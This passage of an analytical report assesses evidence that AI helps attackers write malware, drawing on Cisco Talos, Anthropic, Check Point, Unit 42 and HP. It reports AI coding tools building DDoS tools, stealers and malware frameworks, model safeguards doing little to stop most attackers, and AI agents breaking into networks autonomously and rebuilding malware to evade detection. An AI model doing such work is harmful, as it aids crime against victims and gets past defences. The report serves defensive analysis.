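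HP's Patrick Schläpfer also said that AI would let novices launch "more damaging attacks". The French invoice is poor evidence for that, because the damage would have come from AsyncRAT, not from the scripts. Proofpoint had made a similar point about its own case.

### What novices have managed with AI

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of attackers' prompt logs, which AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the user's machine. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the logs online through their own security mistakes. With prompt logs, researchers don't have to infer AI use from code comments. They can also see what attackers understood and where they got stuck.

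One attacker wanted a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. The attacker seemed to know little about programming but obtained a tool with the basic functions, then depended on the AI for every fix. The attacker apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs that could send the traffic. Talos did not report a successful attack with the tool, and criminals could download or rent similar tools long before chatbots existed.

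Another person knew bulk email well but had limited programming skills. The AI built and ran a platform designed to handle tens of millions of contact records. Throughout the logged period, the platform's messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity, and Gmail eventually restricted them. The AI spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

A French-speaking attacker got further, using AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a flaw in popular web software, into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. Talos rated the attacker a novice-to-intermediate programmer but intermediate at running attacks. The target list held 9,180 hosts, and the stolen files came from 54 targets, about 0.6% of that number. The code worked well enough to steal these files despite duplicated sections and features that didn't work as intended. Talos recovered this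 attacker's instruction files but no conversation with the AI, so the AI's share of the work is less certain than in the other cases. The only link between this attacker and the French invoice is the language.

Cisco Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced malware that ran, but they struggled to improve it. The AI models' safeguards did little to stop most of the attackers. Talos did not say how many people it studied, and its method over-represents attackers who carelessly left their logs exposed. The cases show that novices can get working malware from AI, but not how many do so or how many would have managed without it.

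### What AI companies have seen in their own accounts

AI companies can observe misuse even when attackers make no mistakes. In October 2024, the month after HP's report, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations that tried to misuse ChatGPT that year. The figure includes influence campaigns, so it doesn't measure how many people used ChatGPT to write malware.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used the company's AI model, Claude, to help write malware.

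Anthropic also gave each account holder a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the person's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of people rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) acknowledge in the longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also warn that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

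Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for roughly 8% of the variation. The least skilled people used AI for an average of about 16 different attack techniques, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

Anthropic and Talos measured different things, which is why this finding seems to contradict Talos's conclusion that skill matters a great deal. Anthropic's score depends heavily on what people asked Claude to do and the harm that might follow, while Talos looked at what the finished tools could do. A novice can now attempt much the same range of techniques as an expert and still get worse results.

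Anthropic went further in September, with a heading in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The company assessed how much AI had helped in terms of speed, scale and depth, using cases that it chose because they were notable and said were not typical. Several of the people involved were not novices. One operation was consistent with a known Russian espionage group, and another included two computing students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. A lone French-speaking activist exploited a previously undocumented weakness in the website software WordPress against at least four sites, but Anthropic did not establish what the activist could do without Claude. The cases are better evidence that a few people can now do the work of a large team than that beginners can do the work of experts.

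Nearly all the organisations that have published evidence on this question have a commercial interest in it. HP, Cisco, Check Point, Symantec and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they benefit if threats look serious and those products look effective. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI, so they benefit if their models look powerful and their monitoring looks strict. Their findings may still be right, but outsiders can rarely inspect the data behind them.

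### Whether AI makes attackers faster

The best-documented case of AI speeding up malware development is VoidLink, a Linux malware framework whose planning files showed that an AI had written most of it. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the developer had left a folder on a server open to the public. The folder contained source code, work plans for three supposed teams, and helper files that the AI coding tool TRAE had created automatically. These helper files preserved key parts of the developer's instructions, although Check Point did not have the full conversation.

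The source code closely followed the detailed coding rules in the plans, but human programmers follow written rules too, so this alone doesn't show that AI wrote it. The dates are stronger evidence. The earliest plan was from 27 November 2025, and a test file shows that the code had passed 88,000 lines by 4 December. That is over 12,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write by hand.

Check Point then gave the plans to the same coding tool, which produced code resembling VoidLink in structure and content. This was a much stronger test than HP's reproduction of the VBScript, because Check Point used the attacker's specifications instead of its own prompts.

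The plans scheduled 30 weeks of work, and VoidLink was functional after one. An AI had probably written the schedule too, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much AI sped up the developer. The developer also started from a small existing codebase and, in Check Point's judgement, was already capable. By contrast, Check Point Research found that users of criminal forums typically ask an AI for malware as if typing a query into a search engine, and that their results remain fairly unsophisticated.

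Talos also found skilled attackers who had automated much of their work. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, which could break into a network and keep access to it without human help. Talos found that the operators had compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

HP's later research also suggests that AI speeds up malware production. Its March 2026 report described attackers who assembled campaigns from inexpensive components bought on criminal forums and used AI to write some of the scripts. Unrelated groups used identical intermediate stages with different lures and payloads. "They are not using AI to raise the bar," Holland said in ITPro's *DIY hackers are turning to 'flat-pack' malware components to speed up attacks*. He said they were using it to work faster and with less effort, and that many were sacrificing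 quality for speed and cost.

In MSSP Alert's *Attackers Relying More on AI, Inexpensive Components in Campaigns, HP Says*, Holland described how attackers' use of AI had changed over three years. They had once used it mostly for phishing emails and fake websites, but had recently started using it for scripts that download and install payloads. HP still recognised such scripts partly by their "verbose comments", so its evidence for this trend has the same weakness as its 2024 judgement. The coverage also gives no measurement of the time attackers saved.

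Holland's view that attackers are not becoming more sophisticated appears to conflict with Anthropic's finding that AI makes them more capable. Much of the difference probably comes from what each company sees. HP mostly sees malicious emails and downloads that reach its customers' computers, where low-effort attacks still work and criminals have little reason to improve them. Anthropic sees people using an advanced AI model, and its September report concentrates on the most striking cases. AI could easily make ordinary criminals faster while making a smaller number of ambitious attackers more capable.

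### From droppers to payloads

In the September 2024 interview with SecurityWeek, Holland also predicted that attackers would move from AI-written droppers to AI-written payloads, and said this would "certainly happen within the next couple of years".

HP found a likely example about 15 months later, in early January 2026, when its software stopped the fake wallet-recovery tool that HP believed someone had vibe-coded. Unlike the scripts in the French invoice, this Python program was itself the payload, and HP Wolf Security found that it sent the stolen data to the attacker through the chat service Discord. This fits the forecast, although the evidence for AI was again the style of the code.

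VoidLink, which was working a month earlier, confirms the forecast more firmly. The forecast may have come true even sooner with FunkSec, a ransomware program that encrypts victims' files and demands payment. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, notes that several researchers believe an LLM helped write FunkSec. Unit 42 examined seven versions from the first six days of January 2025 and took that pace as a further sign of AI help, but this is weak evidence, because programmers often build several versions of a program in a single day.

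### Whether attacks succeed more often

Unit 42 also tried to measure how much AI-enabled malware reaches real targets. It collected 405 samples from published research, the malware-sharing site VirusTotal and its own analysis service, then searched its customers' telemetry for them. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on customers' computers, and Unit 42 said its products had blocked every sample used against a customer. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached.

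This 3% is not the share of AI-written malware that reaches victims. Unit 42 counted any sample in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding, so a program with "ChatGPT" in its filename qualified. The data from customer computers covers only December 2024 to June 2025, ending 14 months before the report came out, so it could not have included VoidLink or the Python infostealer. Unit 42 searched by file hash, which finds only exact copies, so it would have missed any altered version. The collection also would not have included malware whose AI origin nobody had noticed.

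The list of the 12 samples reveals another complication. Three of their hashes also appear in the list that Symantec published in July 2024 with its report on suspected AI-written scripts:

| Start of file hash | Unit 42's label | Symantec's label |
|---|---|---|
| 4fb58687 | Rhadamanthys stealer | Rhadamanthys |
| bb932056 | Oyster backdoor/CleanBoost | CleanUpLoader |
| c398b3e0 | COM hijacking DLL | CleanUpLoader |

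The full hashes match, so these are the same files. Oyster and CleanUpLoader are two names for the same malware. Symantec had suspected that AI was used to write the scripts that delivered these payloads, but did not suggest it had written the payloads. Unit 42 likewise described its Rhadamanthys sample as the end of an AI-enabled infection chain, although it linked the third file to lures with AI branding. In these campaigns, as in the one HP found, the suspected AI code was in the delivery scripts. Under Unit 42's rules, the copy of AsyncRAT from the French invoice could also have counted as AI-enabled malware.

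Of the remaining nine samples, one was a fake recipe application with a backdoor. It reached more than 50 organisations, the most of any sample, but Unit 42 classed it as AI branding and did not say that AI had written it. The other eight were versions of FunkSec, although Unit 42 mentions only seven in its text. FunkSec is therefore the only malware on the list that researchers believe was itself written with AI's help.

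Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how it behaves when it runs, so existing defences still catch it. A case in Anthropic's September report may be an exception. An operation linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to alter and rebuild it until they no longer did. This could get past defences that recognise known files, although software that watches what a program does may be harder to evade. Anthropic said only that such attackers could "in theory" outpace defenders.

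HP's quarterly reports provide a rough check on whether malicious email has become better at getting past scanners. Of the email threats HP caught, the share that had already passed a gateway scanner rose from at least 12% in the quarter of the French invoice to 14% in the last quarter of 2025, which ITPro presented as a sign of attackers' growing success. It then fell to 11% in the following quarter. These figures cover all email threats, not just those written with AI, and an email that passes a scanner has not yet infected anyone. A large improvement due to AI would probably have shown up in the figures, but a small one could easily be hidden by normal variation between quarters.
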